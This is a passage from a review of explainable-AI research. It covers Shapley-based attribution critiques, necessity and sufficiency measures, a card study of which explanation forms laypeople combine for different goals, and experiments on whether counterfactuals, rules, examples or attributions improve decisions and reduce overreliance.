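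Huang and Marques-Silva answer this by quoting earlier work by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who wrote that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets zero. Most readers would take "the prediction" to mean the one in front of them. Shapley values have a weaker property, which guarantees zero only for features that add nothing at any stage. So the criticism refutes a common reading of the numbers rather than the mathematics: a feature with a nonzero value need not have played a part in this patient's prediction.

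Choosing another baseline doesn't solve the problem. If the patient is compared only with others who have fasted, the long-term test gets zero, as it should. But having fasted, which is half of her rule, also gets zero.

*The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws solely to the choice of v, the function that assigns a value to each set of known features. SHAP uses the average prediction as this value. The paper proposes using 1 if the set is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise, and leaves the rest of the Shapley calculation unchanged. The patient who has fasted then gets 0.5 for having fasted, 0.5 for the negative fasting test and 0 for the long-term test. When both tests are positive, the fasting test gets ⅔, and having fasted and the long-term test get ⅙ each, so the misleading zero disappears as well.

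*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) lists the properties that a function that scores features should have. The main one is that a feature gets a score of zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The function should also work when the classes have names but no numerical values, which rules out taking averages.

These corrected scores are closer to rules, but they are never negative, so they can no longer show that a feature counted against the prediction. For the patient with a score of 80, they would be 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which doesn't show that exercise takes off five points. They also take a lot of computation. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) concludes that the new functions are at least as hard to compute as the old ones, and *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) notes that the number of minimal sets can grow exponentially.

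### Necessity and sufficiency

Mothilal and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, looked for a link that doesn't require listing every minimal set. They argue that counterfactuals mainly show which feature values are necessary for a prediction, while LIME and SHAP are closer to measuring which values are sufficient. They then use a counterfactual search to test both properties:

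necessity = share of searches that succeed when only this feature may change

sufficiency = share that succeed when every feature may change − share that succeed when this feature must stay fixed

For the diabetes patient, changing only her blood sugar alters the prediction, so blood sugar has a necessity of 1. If her blood sugar is fixed, changing her weight can still alter the prediction, so blood sugar has a sufficiency of 0. Weight has the same two values. The prediction is certain to stay the same only when both features are fixed, so the pair has a sufficiency of 1. Testing features one at a time would miss this, so *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) evaluates subsets of features.

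Mothilal and colleagues tested the three highest-ranked features from LIME and SHAP on 200 cases from each of three datasets, one about incomes and two about loans. In the German credit data, changing any one of these features produced a counterfactual less than half of the time, and often less than 30% of the time. Changing the other 17 features instead worked almost every time, though 17 features leave far more room for change than one. Sufficiency was also low in the income and German credit data, where fixing a top feature made counterfactuals hardly any harder to find.

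They also built a feature ranking from counterfactuals by counting how often each feature changed. In the German credit data, the features that LIME ranked 13th and 18th were the top two in this ranking for 98% of the test cases. Part of this difference is probably due to the search method, DiCE, which looks for counterfactuals that differ from one another, and this makes it more likely to change unusual features. A second search method without this requirement gave rankings that agreed better with LIME and SHAP than with DiCE. So disagreement between two forms can depend as much on the algorithm as on the forms themselves.

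The differences grew with the number of features. For a model with over 200 features that predicted hospital admissions, DiCE ranked triage information highest, LIME ranked the patient's main complaint highest, and SHAP ranked demographic features highest. A hospital checking the model for bias could reach very different conclusions depending on which method it used.

### How people handle conflicting explanations

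Data scientists regularly run into this problem. Sarpong and Commey cite a 2022 study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that the practitioners Krishna and colleagues interviewed couldn't reliably resolve such disagreements.

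Testing which explanation is more faithful may not resolve the disagreement, because the tests can conflict too. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the general requirement of faithfulness is incomplete. Each criterion fills in the missing details differently.

Kathirgamanathan and colleagues treat contradictions as something to investigate. In their display for the German credit model, TreeSHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME all agreed about the effect of having other instalment plans, but the rule counts indicated the opposite effect, so they advise caution about that feature. When a feature has few rules and attributions near zero, they consider the evidence too weak to call it a disagreement. An expert is then supposed to resolve the contradictions and improve the data, rules or explanation method, but they left that step to future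 work.

People without technical training may not notice a conflict, or may not know what to do about it. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 participants to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI. Some saw only its overall advice, while others also saw separate assessments based on the car's photographs and its specifications. The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust the AI more.

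Participants still trusted the advice more when they saw that the assessments agreed. They accepted 80% of correct advice, up from 71%, but rejected only 25% of wrong advice, down from 37.5%. Seeing a disagreement had almost no effect. The experiment was about two kinds of data, not two forms of explanation, but people could easily make the same mistake with a rule and an attribution. Both describe the same model, so their agreement is not independent evidence about whether the patient has diabetes.

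Conflicting explanations were more clearly a problem in a study of misinformation. In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined explanations of a claim's wording with explanations of its social context, such as who had shared it. In their first experiment, which used claims about COVID-19, participants judged claims more accurately when the two explanations agreed than when they saw only one. When the explanations conflicted, participants did no better than with no explanation. Some examined the claim more critically, while others relied on what they already believed. However, these explanations supported opposite verdicts, whereas a rule and an attribution usually explain the same verdict.

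### What a display should tell the reader

Mishra and colleagues suggest three remedies, which they have not tested: show the separate assessments only when they conflict, state what a conflict means for the AI's reliability, and explain the conflict itself. The second needs evidence that a designer may not have. For example, the diabetes patient's rule and attribution differ because they explain different outputs, so the difference doesn't indicate that her prediction is wrong. A warning would be justified only if the clinic had checked its records and found more errors among patients whose explanations differ.

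Explaining the conflict is more practical. The display should show which output each form explains, along with the baseline and the cut-off. The diabetes patient might read: "Your exercise takes 5 points off your score compared with the clinic's average. It doesn't affect your risk group, which depends on your blood sugar and weight." If other rules also guarantee her prediction, the display should show that too, or she may assume that features outside this rule couldn't have guaranteed it.

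The patient who fasted needs a different note, because her attribution and rule explain the same output: "A positive long-term test often raises the prediction, but the model didn't use yours because you had fasted." A designer can find such cases by changing one feature at a time and rerunning the model. This takes little computation, but it misses features that matter only in combination. If the model is small enough, listing the minimal contrastive sets will catch those too.

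## Which forms do people choose together, and for which goals?

In 2019, Jin and colleagues asked 32 adults around Vancouver which forms of explanation they would like to see, using paper cards that each showed one form. They recruited the participants through online boards and posters in libraries and community centres. Half were women, ages ranged from 19 to 73, and none had technical knowledge of AI or data science. Only six said they used AI in work or life, for things such as playing music or navigating traffic. AI chatbots have since become common, so laypeople today might have different expectations.

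### The card study

The study used four imaginary tasks: pricing a house for sale, checking one's risk of diabetes, deciding whether to buy a self-driving car, and preparing for a biology exam with a tool that recognises birds. Jin and colleagues chose tasks that people can judge with common sense. The tasks cover different kinds of data, from tables to photographs and video.

Interviews lasted 67 minutes on average and had two rounds. In the first, a researcher presented situations in which someone might want an explanation and asked what the participant would need to know. The researcher introduced the cards in the second round. After a five-minute tutorial, participants chose the useful cards for each situation, ranked them and gave reasons. They could pick any number of cards, change them or draw new ones. The researcher then asked whether the chosen cards would meet the goal.

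Besides the eight forms of explanation, the cards covered the input, the output, the model's performance and the dataset. The researchers counted the flow chart, a second version of the decision tree, separately.

The researchers made the explanations on the cards without a model, choosing sensible features for each task and filling in the rest with placeholders. This let them compare many forms with little effort, but no participant had to deal with an unfaithful explanation or a wrong prediction. A few people chose a card because they liked a feature on it. The researchers asked them what they would do if that feature were missing, but acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of a form from its content, its design and the task.

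### What people chose for each goal

The interviews produced 248 sets of cards, about eight per person. The table shows the eleven goals, the tasks in which each came up, and the most popular cards, with the number of sets that included each card.

| Goal | Task | Sets | Most popular cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrating trust | House, diabetes, bird | 38 | Output 20, performance 20, feature attribution 17 |
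| Ensuring safety | Car | 10 | Feature attribution 9, similar example 7, decision tree 6, performance 6 |
| Detecting bias | Diabetes, car | 20 | Feature attribution 12, performance 12, typical example 10 |
| Checking a surprising prediction | All four | 46 | Feature attribution 28, similar example 25, decision tree 23 |
| Checking an expected prediction | House, diabetes | 21 | Feature attribution 13, similar example 12, typical example 10 |
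| Telling similar cases apart | Bird | 14 | Decision rule 12, counterfactual example 10, flow chart 8 |
| Learning from the AI | Bird | 14 | Decision rule 12, flow chart 10 |
| Improving the predicted outcome | House, diabetes | 22 | Counterfactual example 18, feature shape 13, feature attribution 11 |
| Communicating with others | House, diabetes, car | 38 | Feature attribution 27, output 21, decision tree 17, performance 17 |
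| Writing a report | Bird | 14 | Decision rule 12, flow chart 7 |
| Weighing several objectives | Diabetes, car | 11 | Feature attribution 8, input 7, performance 7 |

The feature attribution card was the most popular, appearing in 143 of the 248 sets. It was in at least half of the sets for eight of the eleven goals. Similar examples appeared in 110 sets, decision trees in 105 and rules in 98. Feature shape appeared in only 57, but it requires tabular data, so the car and bird tasks did not include this card.

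In an earlier account, Jin and colleagues divide some of the same counts by larger totals, such as 28 out of 61 for attributions of a surprising prediction, so the order of the cards is more certain than the percentages.

A bigger problem is that several goals came up in only one task. Telling similar cases apart, writing a report and learning came up only in the bird task, and people preferred rules for all three. The results don't show whether they did so because rules suit these goals or because people looking at photographs of birds want some text to go with them.

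#### Trust, surprise and bias

Participants relied heavily on the context cards to decide whether to trust the AI. One said that judging a diabetes prediction requires medical knowledge, so the AI's accuracy would be enough. Others cared about the company's reputation or a government's approval, which no explanation of the model can supply. Some wanted to test the AI themselves, for instance by riding in a self-driving car.

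Similar examples also affected people's feelings. One participant, aged 33, had thought diabetes unlikely until the card described a comparable person who had it. The performance figures appealed to this participant's brain, but the example "got me in the gut". This reaction may be a reason for caution. The person on the card was invented, and an equally vivid real case could also make a bad model seem accurate.

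When a prediction surprised them, most participants wanted to know why the AI had made it. A list of important features let them compare what the AI relied on most with what they considered important, and check whether it had all the relevant information. Some were confident enough in their own judgement that they would have stopped trusting the AI without looking at an explanation. One participant who disagreed with the AI expected to be "extremely convinced" after working through the chosen cards. This participant was imagining a real system, and the cards themselves contained no evidence that the prediction was right.

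People cared less about explanations when they agreed with the prediction, and one said explanations would "waste my time". Those who still chose explanation cards mostly picked the same ones as when a prediction surprised them. They wanted reasons to give other people, such as a buyer who thinks the house is too expensive, or ideas for improving the outcome.

To check for bias, participants wanted accuracy figures for their own group and signs that the training data included people like them. One woman said she would worry less about the diabetes model if its typical case resembled her, and more if it was a man with very different features. Accuracy broken down by group would address her concern much more directly, because one typical patient shows little about how often the model is wrong for women.

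Some participants wanted a feature shape because it can show whether the prediction changes with sex, age or ethnicity. Such a change isn't always unfair, because diabetes is more common in some groups. Participants who knew this wanted the model to take it into account.

In the car task, people worried most about rare dangers, such as a dog running into the road. Many chose similar examples to address this concern, but they wanted to see a variety of traffic situations rather than scenes close to an ordinary drive. Jin and colleagues report that these comments later inspired an algorithm that looks for unusual cases in which the model's mistakes would have serious consequences.

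#### Improvement, learning and reports

The clearest preference was for counterfactual examples when the goal was to improve the outcome. They appeared in 18 of 22 sets, and one house seller deciding on renovations called this "the only card I would choose". Feature shape was also popular because it shows how much a change would achieve. One participant noted that someone on the flat part of the exercise curve would gain little by exercising more.

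People looked for features they could control and ignored the rest. One participant was disappointed by a feature interaction card about floor area and number of rooms because neither could be changed. Rules, which were very popular in the bird task, appeared in only 3 of the 22 sets chosen for improvement.

In the bird task, the exam required a short written statement on how to recognise a bird or tell it from another. A rule about the bird's beak and tail is almost a complete answer, so it isn't surprising that rules were popular. But one participant objected that the rule on the card could apply to many other birds. Many participants wanted text and pictures together, so that the picture would show what the words meant. None of the 42 sets chosen for the goals of telling birds apart, learning or reporting included the performance card.

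Jin and colleagues group most of the goals under two motives. People first want to verify the AI's predictions, and once they trust the AI, they want to use it to improve their own situation or knowledge. Feature attributions and examples were popular for verification, but the choices varied with the person and the task.

### Which cards went together

The 248 sets contained 1,128 cards, an average of about 4.5 per set, of which 3.2 were explanations and 1.3 gave context. People clearly liked having several kinds of information, but adding a card took no effort, and in a real system they would have to read each one. One participant worried that a separate graph for each feature would overload the page.

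Participants judged that their combination would meet the goal in 231 of 279 responses (83%). Jin and colleagues take this as evidence that the forms can serve as building blocks. It is weaker evidence that people need combinations, because participants did not also rate their best single card, and they were rating combinations they had just made in front of the researcher.

To see which cards belonged together, the researchers placed them on a chart where cards that people tended to choose together are close to each other. They then applied k-means clustering, which divides points into a given number of groups so that each point is near the centre of its group. It produced four clusters:

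- output, performance and dataset
- feature attribution, decision rule, decision tree and flow chart
- similar, typical and counterfactual examples, and the input
- feature shape and feature interaction

The input card ended up grouped with the examples because an example is hard to use without a case to compare it with. Some participants used their own case as a reference point and placed the examples beside it.

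Feature attribution clustered with the rules rather than with the other feature-based forms. In the bird task, one participant explained that the highlighted picture showed what the rule described. Feature shape and feature interaction may have formed a cluster simply because both were available only in the house and diabetes tasks.

The clusters cover all goals at once and can hide combinations that people chose for a particular goal. The counts for each goal reveal some of these. If n₁ of N sets include one card and n₂ include another, the number that include both is at least:

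n₁ + n₂ − N

Of the 14 sets for telling birds apart, 12 included a rule and 10 included a counterfactual example, so at least 8 included both.

| Goal | Pair of cards | Sets with both |
|---|---|---|
| Telling similar cases apart | Decision rule (12) and counterfactual example (10) | At least 8 of 14 |
| Ensuring safety | Feature attribution (9) and similar example (7) | At least 6 of 10 |
| Learning from the AI | Decision rule (12) and feature attribution (8) | At least 6 of 14 |
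| Improving the predicted outcome | Counterfactual example (18) and feature shape (13) | At least 9 of 22 |
| Checking a surprising prediction | Feature attribution (28) and similar example (25) | At least 7 of 46 |

The two cards in each of these pairs are of different types (feature, example or rule), and in four of the five pairs they also come from different clusters. This doesn't prove that people saw the two cards as complementary, since two popular cards will often end up in the same set by chance.

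Jin and colleagues also clustered the goals into four groups: trust, communication and surprising predictions; safety, bias and multiple objectives; expected predictions and improvement; and learning, reports and telling cases apart. They used the total number of times people chose each card, not the share of sets that included it. The first group contains the three goals with the most sets, while the goals in the last group have 14 sets each and all come from the bird task. The clusters may therefore reflect how the researchers distributed the goals more than what the goals have in common.

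### Combinations that participants asked for

Some of the most useful comments were about connections between cards. People wanted examples to show which features were the same and which differed. One participant suggested a table like those shops use to compare products, with their own house in one column. Another didn't want to read descriptions of patients and asked for a table with the important features highlighted, which would combine an example with a feature attribution.

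Others wanted details only on demand. One participant suggested clicking on a feature in the attribution to open its feature shape, adding that not everyone would click. Jin and colleagues note that designers can build this into the interface, as in the Gamut system, or into the algorithm, as in COGAM. For feature interactions, people wanted to pick two features themselves or have the system suggest pairs with a strong joint effect.

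Many participants also looked for their own case in explanations of the whole model. They wanted a mark showing their house's position on the feature shape, and the researchers added one after the first five interviews. With rules and trees, they followed the branch that applied to them and ignored the others. One asked to see only the rules related to their own house's features. Another suggested a short tree with a rough price range, where clicking a branch would add features and narrow the range.

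One participant wanted more than a mark on the curve and asked the AI to draw the feature shape with all other features kept similar to those of their own house. That would be one of the individual lines that Goldstein and colleagues proposed adding to the average curve. The participant, a layperson, had found a real weakness of the standard method without knowing the mathematics.

The dataset card prompted a similar idea. Someone with a family history of diabetes was surprised by a predicted risk of only 10%. They wanted to use the dataset to find their own position in the population, and then choose similar people to look at as examples.

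Jin and colleagues suggest a combination of their own, an example that is both typical of its class and similar to the input. A slim 35-year-old might then see a patient of about the same age and build who clearly has diabetes. This patient would be easier to relate to than the typical diabetic, and less ambiguous than a similar patient close to the cut-off. But an example can't always be both typical and similar, so the algorithm would need a rule for trading one against the other.

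### How participants misread the cards

The researchers checked that participants understood the cards before the selection began, but some misunderstandings remained. These make the counts less reliable, because a participant who misread a card was choosing something other than the form it showed.

Some people treated feature attributions as causes. One participant saw that body weight mattered more than exercise and concluded that changing their diet would be better than going to the gym. The attribution doesn't show how either change would affect their health, and exercise can also affect weight. Another participant planned to focus on blood sugar instead of calorie intake because blood sugar contributed more, as if the two were independent. Jin and colleagues recommend warning users that changing an important feature may not change the outcome in the real world.

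The typical example was probably the least understood of the popular cards. Jin and colleagues report that only seven participants explicitly grasped the idea, while most took it for another similar example. People chose it 94 times, but many of them probably wanted to see comparable cases. This misunderstanding also casts doubt on the finding that half of the sets for detecting bias included a typical example.

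Similar examples confused people when they had different predictions, because some participants read the card as a list of possible answers. One complained that it had "too many choices". This is understandable in the bird task, where the examples were nearly identical birds with different names.

Seven people found decision trees hard to interpret, although the trees in the study were small, and one had only two features and two levels. Others called the tree the most logical card, and it was the third most popular overall. One participant liked its logic but would not have used it to explain a house price to the family. With photographs of birds, quite a few people ignored the structure of the tree or flow chart and looked only at the highlighted parts of the bird, using it as a feature attribution.

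Rules were easier to read, but some people thought they were instructions that humans had given to the AI. This mistake could lead people to trust a rule because they assume an expert wrote it.

Two participants didn't understand counterfactual examples and couldn't tell them from feature attributions, because both cards highlighted features, though for different reasons. Even people who understood the counterfactual card could find it unhelpful. One participant said it helped them remember the differences between two birds, but feared it would also make them "remember the wrong thing".

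People had more trouble with feature interaction, and only a few read its heatmap correctly. On the context cards, nearly everyone understood accuracy as a percentage of correct answers, but many struggled with the margin of error for house prices. Some mistook the graph on the dataset card for a feature shape.

### Choosing explanations from theory

*Why these Explanations?* (Lim, Yang and colleagues, 2019) draws on psychology and philosophy, rather than asking people to choose, to try to work out which explanation fits which goal. It builds on the framework by Wang and colleagues. It distinguishes explanations by the question they answer, such as "why?", "why not?", "how to?" and "what if?", and links them to three broad goals: narrowing down the causes of an event, learning something general, and predicting or controlling what happens next.

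They base their argument on the kind of reasoning each goal requires. Someone looking for a cause usually wants to know why one thing happened instead of another. A "why not" explanation answers this question, and a "how to" explanation states what would have to change to get the other result. Someone who wants to learn a general pattern may reason by induction, analogy or deduction. A system can support these with probabilities, similarities and differences between cases, and rules that mark the boundary between groups.

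The choices in the card study partly fit the idea that people reason in several ways. For learning, participants combined rules with attributions and examples, as one would expect. For improving the outcome, their two favourites were counterfactual examples and feature shapes, which answer different questions: "how can I get a different result?" and "what if I changed this feature?", respectively.

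The agreement is weaker for surprising predictions. The theory favours contrastive explanations, but only 13 of the 46 sets included a counterfactual example, while 28 included a feature attribution. One possible reason is that the card showed the wrong contrast. A seller who expected a price of 700,000 wants to know why the model didn't predict 700,000, and a counterfactual example with some other price wouldn't answer that. Jin and colleagues therefore suggest using the person's own prediction as the alternative when that person disagrees with the AI. Another possible reason is that people find a list of features easier to check.

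Lim and colleagues concede that people don't always use explanations as designers expect. In earlier research, users wanted to know how a mobile app would behave in a new situation. Some asked a "what if" question, while others put the app in that situation and then asked why it had behaved as it did. Both groups got their answer, so even a clearly defined goal could be met with more than one type of explanation.

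In 2020, Liao, Gruen and Miller collected questions that users might ask about an AI system, matched them to types of explanation, and matched those types to algorithms. They then used the questions in interviews with 20 user interface designers. According to Jin and colleagues, the interviews produced detailed information about users' needs but did not show that the proposed explanations answer users' questions. They make a similar objection to the framework by Lim and colleagues, which linked goals to explanations without a user study.

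Jin and colleagues also object in general to fixed matches between goals and explanations. If a designer looks up the right explanation for a goal and builds it, users can comment only once changes are expensive. They propose making cards for the specific system, letting its future users combine them, and improving the design on paper before anyone writes code. They warn that their own counts are for reference and don't replace this process. The warning is sensible, but their summary lists suitable goals for each form, and a busy designer may still treat it as the kind of lookup table they criticise.

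A question-based method can record needs that no existing algorithm meets. The card forms all come from existing algorithms, so with cards, such a need comes up only if a participant mentions it or draws a new card. Some participants did raise such needs, including official approval and someone to hold liable for mistakes.

### Would experts choose differently?

The card study left out domain experts such as doctors and bankers, mainly because they are hard to recruit and few of them were using AI for important decisions. Experts could well choose differently, since a doctor can compare the medical reasons with the patient's records, while the layperson who was satisfied with an accuracy figure could not judge those reasons. Some clinicians in Wang and colleagues' study wanted to see similar patients even if the diagnoses differed, whereas such a mixture confused some of the laypeople.

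Jin and colleagues report that guidelines for explainable AI in medicine now recommend using the forms to find out which one, or which combination, suits the clinicians who will work with a system. A hospital that follows this advice could put real explanations from its own model on the cards, including some for wrong predictions, so that clinicians choose between explanations they might see in practice.

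## Does any single form lead to better decisions?

So far, no form of explanation has reliably helped people make better decisions. Counterfactuals, examples and attributions have each led to the best decisions in at least one experiment and made no difference in another.

The experiments also measure different things, and a form of explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another. Accuracy is the share of people's decisions that are right. Reliance is how often they follow the AI, and overreliance is following it when it is wrong. Understanding can mean that they can predict what the model will do, or only that they feel they understand it.

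### Four forms in a loan task

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, by Cau and Spano, tests feature-based, example-based and rule-based explanations in one experiment. Each of the 288 participants accepted or rejected loan applications using one of six screens. One screen had no AI. Another gave the AI's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its overall accuracy of 83%. The other four gave the same information and one type of explanation each: three similar applicants, a SHAP feature attribution, a rule from Anchors, or three counterfactual applicants from DiCE.

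Participants practised on eight loan applications, learning the right answer after each, and then judged eight more without feedback. They earned 12 pence for each correct decision. Most had little experience of approving loans. The AI was right about only five of the eight applications, because Cau and Spano wanted enough wrong predictions to study overreliance.

Cau and Spano expected attributions to produce the most accurate decisions, but no form of explanation met the significance threshold they had planned. Compared with having no AI, counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 1.5 and attributions by about 1.4. Someone with an even chance of being right would move to about 60% with counterfactuals and 58% with attributions. The p-values, which give the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect, were 0.015 and 0.035.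 They had set the threshold at 0.01 because they were testing several hypotheses. A looser threshold wouldn't have shown that counterfactuals work better than attributions, since the two estimates are almost the same.

The table shows how often the 240 participants who had an AI followed its advice.

| AI's advice | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 88% (2 applications) | 57% (3 applications) |
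| Wrong | 79% (2 applications) | 72% (1 application) |

Overall, people followed 77% of the wrong advice but only 69% of the right advice. They made the correct decision 52% of the time, so they would have done better by copying the AI, which was right 62.5% of the time. The study used only eight applications, so one or two misleading ones could account for much of this pattern. High stated confidence from the AI multiplied the odds that people followed its advice by about 3.4, a clearer effect than any explanation had.

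The best evidence for counterfactuals comes from an analysis that Cau and Spano added after seeing these results, in which they separated the applications the AI got right from those it got wrong. If the coefficients follow the usual coding, counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 2.4 when the AI was wrong and made almost no difference when it was right. Cau and Spano stress in their summary that counterfactuals increased reliance on correct advice, but the numbers fit better with people resisting wrong advice. That effect would be valuable, but the evidence for it rests on three applications and one of many unplanned comparisons, so another experiment would have to confirm it.

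Similar examples had no measurable effect, although their screen looked almost the same as the one for counterfactuals. Both screens showed three other applicants and highlighted the values that differed. This suggests that the choice of cases can matter more than the layout.

Cau and Spano also measured need for cognition, a personality trait reflecting how much someone enjoys demanding thought. With explanations, people above and below the median were about equally accurate and found the task about equally hard. Cau and Spano still recommend tailoring explanations to personality traits. Other traits may matter, but this result gives designers no reason to sort users by need for cognition.

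A later reanalysis is more favourable to attributions. *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) combined data from the loan task and a task about screening job candidates. It compared people who saw attributions with people who saw either rules or descriptions of the whole model. The regression implies that, when the AI was right, attributions raised accuracy from about 49% to 59% if the AI's confidence was low and from about 73% to 81% if it was high.

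But when the AI is right, following it is the same as deciding correctly, so an explanation that only made people more obedient would also produce this result. The harder test is how people decide when the AI is wrong, and the reanalysis has only 133 such decisions, all with low AI confidence. In these, attributions seemed to reduce overreliance among people with a low need for cognition and increase it among those with a high one. The size of the effect is unclear because the text reports a fall from 28% to 11% in the first group, while the regression table implies a fall from about 81% to 62%.

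### Counterfactuals with ranges

A counterfactual usually gives a single alternative, such as the same house with 20 more square metres. An interval counterfactual instead gives a range for each feature. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues tested whether ranges help in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (2026). They gave 236 participants the details of houses and divided the participants into four groups, which received feature importance scores, single-point counterfactuals, interval counterfactuals or no explanation.

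In the first part, participants saw the AI's predicted price and estimated the true one. Only the interval group made significantly smaller errors than the group without explanations. The estimated reductions in error, on the scale of the statistical model, were 0.164 for intervals, 0.123 for single points and 0.097 for importance scores, but the differences between the three forms of explanation were not significant.

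The data from Röber and colleagues support the claim that intervals helped in this task, but not their stronger claim that the results "clearly show the superiority of interval explanations over other tested explanation types". One form can differ significantly from the control group while another falls just short of significance, even if the two forms hardly differ from each other.

In the second part, participants saw neither the AI's prediction nor the explanation, and estimated both the price and what the AI would predict. No group did better than another on either estimate, so whatever helped in the first part didn't carry over to new houses. People may have used the range to adjust their estimates without learning how the model works.

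In the third part, participants chose between their own estimate and the AI's. The interval group chose the AI's more often than the control group did, but this difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features. Participants generally made larger errors when they relied on their own estimates, so choosing the AI's was usually sensible, but the same tendency would be harmful in a task with a worse model.

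Another experiment compared the two kinds of counterfactual directly, and it supports ranges more strongly. People who saw ranges understood the system better than people who saw single points, both by their own account and on an objective test. It may therefore be more useful to ask how much of the model's behaviour each counterfactual covers.

### Text or graphics?

Attributions usually appear as bar charts and rules as text, so comparing them in their usual displays can't separate the effect of form from that of display. One online experiment separated the two. Its 280 participants used an AI's help to estimate either a person's level of obesity or a defendant's risk of reoffending. They saw an attribution, a rule, a counterfactual or no explanation. Half of those with an explanation read it as text, and half saw it as a graph with some accompanying text.

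Participants made a prediction, saw the AI's, and then marked the features they thought the AI had used. Their precision was the share of these features that appeared in the explanation. In the obesity task, precision was highest for rules, with a median of 0.9, and above 0.5 for attributions. For counterfactuals it was about 0.3, no better than without an explanation.

The measure puts counterfactuals at a disadvantage, so the result is not as clear a victory for rules as it looks. The diabetes patient's counterfactual might mention only her weight. A reader who also marks blood sugar would be right about the model but would lose precision because the explanation left it out. The test shows that people can repeat the contents of a rule more exactly, but not that they understand the model or make better decisions. The researchers didn't report whether participants' final predictions were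 more accurate.

In the obesity task, the best way to display an explanation depended on its form. Text helped people find the features in rules and attributions, while a graph worked better for counterfactuals. People who had disagreed with the AI became more confident after seeing a graph than after reading text. They switched to the AI's prediction more readily after a written counterfactual than after a written rule, but form by itself had no significant effect on switching. The reoffending task showed none of these display effects.

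Each combination of task, form and display had only 20 participants, so the detailed pattern may not replicate. The overall finding agrees with *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), which tested explanations of a tool for assessing cancer risk. The study compared two explanation methods, one of them SHAP, and also varied the format. Format often affected comprehension and trust more than the method did. A designer who replaces an attribution chart with a written rule changes both the type of explanation and its format, so any improvement could come from the switch to text.

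### Earlier comparisons

Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, ran one of the first careful comparisons of rules and examples. Healthy volunteers imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and had to choose an insulin dose with advice from a system. The rule-based explanation gave the thresholds behind the advice, such as a lower dose when the temperature was below 10 degrees and a normal dose when it was above 30. The example-based explanation described two past situations, one where the same advice had been correct and one where different advice had been correct.

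Van der Waa and colleagues predicted that rules would improve understanding because they state the decision boundary directly, whereas readers have to infer it from examples. They expected examples to be more persuasive because a past success inspires confidence. They tested these predictions in two separate experiments.

- **Understanding.** The first experiment tested whether participants knew how the system would behave in new situations and why. Rules had a small positive effect.
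- **Persuasion.** The second experiment recorded how often participants followed the advice, whether or not it was correct. Both rules and examples seemed to persuade people, even when the advice was wrong.
- **Task performance.** The second experiment also measured the accuracy of the final decisions. Neither form improved it compared with no explanation.

Van der Waa and colleagues found that rule-based explanations improved understanding, but neither rules nor examples improved performance. They suggest this is because both describe a single decision and leave out the reasons behind it. A patient who knows the rule's 10-degree threshold can predict the advice but still can't tell whether a lower dose is right for her today.

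Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition*, compared examples with feature attributions in an income prediction task and asked participants to think aloud. People given examples performed better than people given attributions, and the examples helped some human-AI teams outperform both the person and the AI working alone. The attributions didn't improve decisions, and they increased overreliance.

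Chen and colleagues attribute this to the intuitions people bring to a task. People need a reason to doubt an AI before they override it. They may expect a different outcome, think a feature shouldn't count so much, or sense that the AI handles such cases badly. An explanation can strengthen or dispel that doubt. If an attribution ranks education highest in an income prediction, most people will find that reasonable and trust the prediction more, whether or not it is right. With examples, a reader can notice that the people shown differ in an important way from the person whose income is being predicted.

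That account fits their results, but examples can also mislead people. Cau and Spano report that an earlier experiment on stock trading found the opposite pattern, with people relying more on the AI when it was confident and wrong if they saw examples rather than attributions or rules. In a task about reoffending, Wang and Yin found that attributions best helped people with some knowledge of the subject understand the model and judge when to trust it.

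Different kinds of example can also have different effects. In 2019, Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook tested typical and contrasting drawings as explanations of a model that recognises sketches. According to the summary in *Comparables XAI* (2026), typical examples improved understanding and increased trust, while contrasting examples revealed the model's limitations. Typical drawings therefore suit a designer who wants people to like the system, but contrasting drawings may be better for helping people notice when it is unreliable.

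In the more recent *Who's the Author?*, Bao, Baumler and colleagues asked 95 people to work out who had written a text. Some saw an example for comparison, the text rewritten in another style, while others saw a list of stylistic features. Neither form raised overall accuracy, but the rewrites helped people rely on the AI more appropriately. Both findings can be true, because the better choices about when to follow the AI may be too few to change overall accuracy, or other errors may offset them.

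### Why the results differ

Part of the answer is how often the AI is right in the experiment. For a decision with two options, a person's accuracy depends on three numbers:

accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − o)

Here a is the AI's accuracy, r is the share of right advice the person follows, and o is the share of wrong advice she follows (her overreliance). In the loan study, this gives 0.625 × 0.695 + 0.375 × 0.232, or about 52%.

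If an explanation is merely persuasive, people might follow 10 percentage points more of both the right and the wrong advice. Their accuracy would then change by 10 × (2a − 1) points, where a is the share of the AI's advice that is right. They would gain 8 points with an AI that is right 90% of the time, gain 2.5 with the loan study's AI, and lose 2 with an AI that is right 40% of the time. The same explanation could therefore look helpful, useless or harmful, even though it never helps anyone tell good advice from bad. An experiment has to report r and o separately to show whether a form of explanation helps people make that distinction.

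*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* illustrates how far the measures can come apart.

The 2026 experiment varied how persuasively a language model's written explanation supported a prediction. Over 6,400 trials, the explanations changed how often people followed the AI but had no detectable effect on accuracy.

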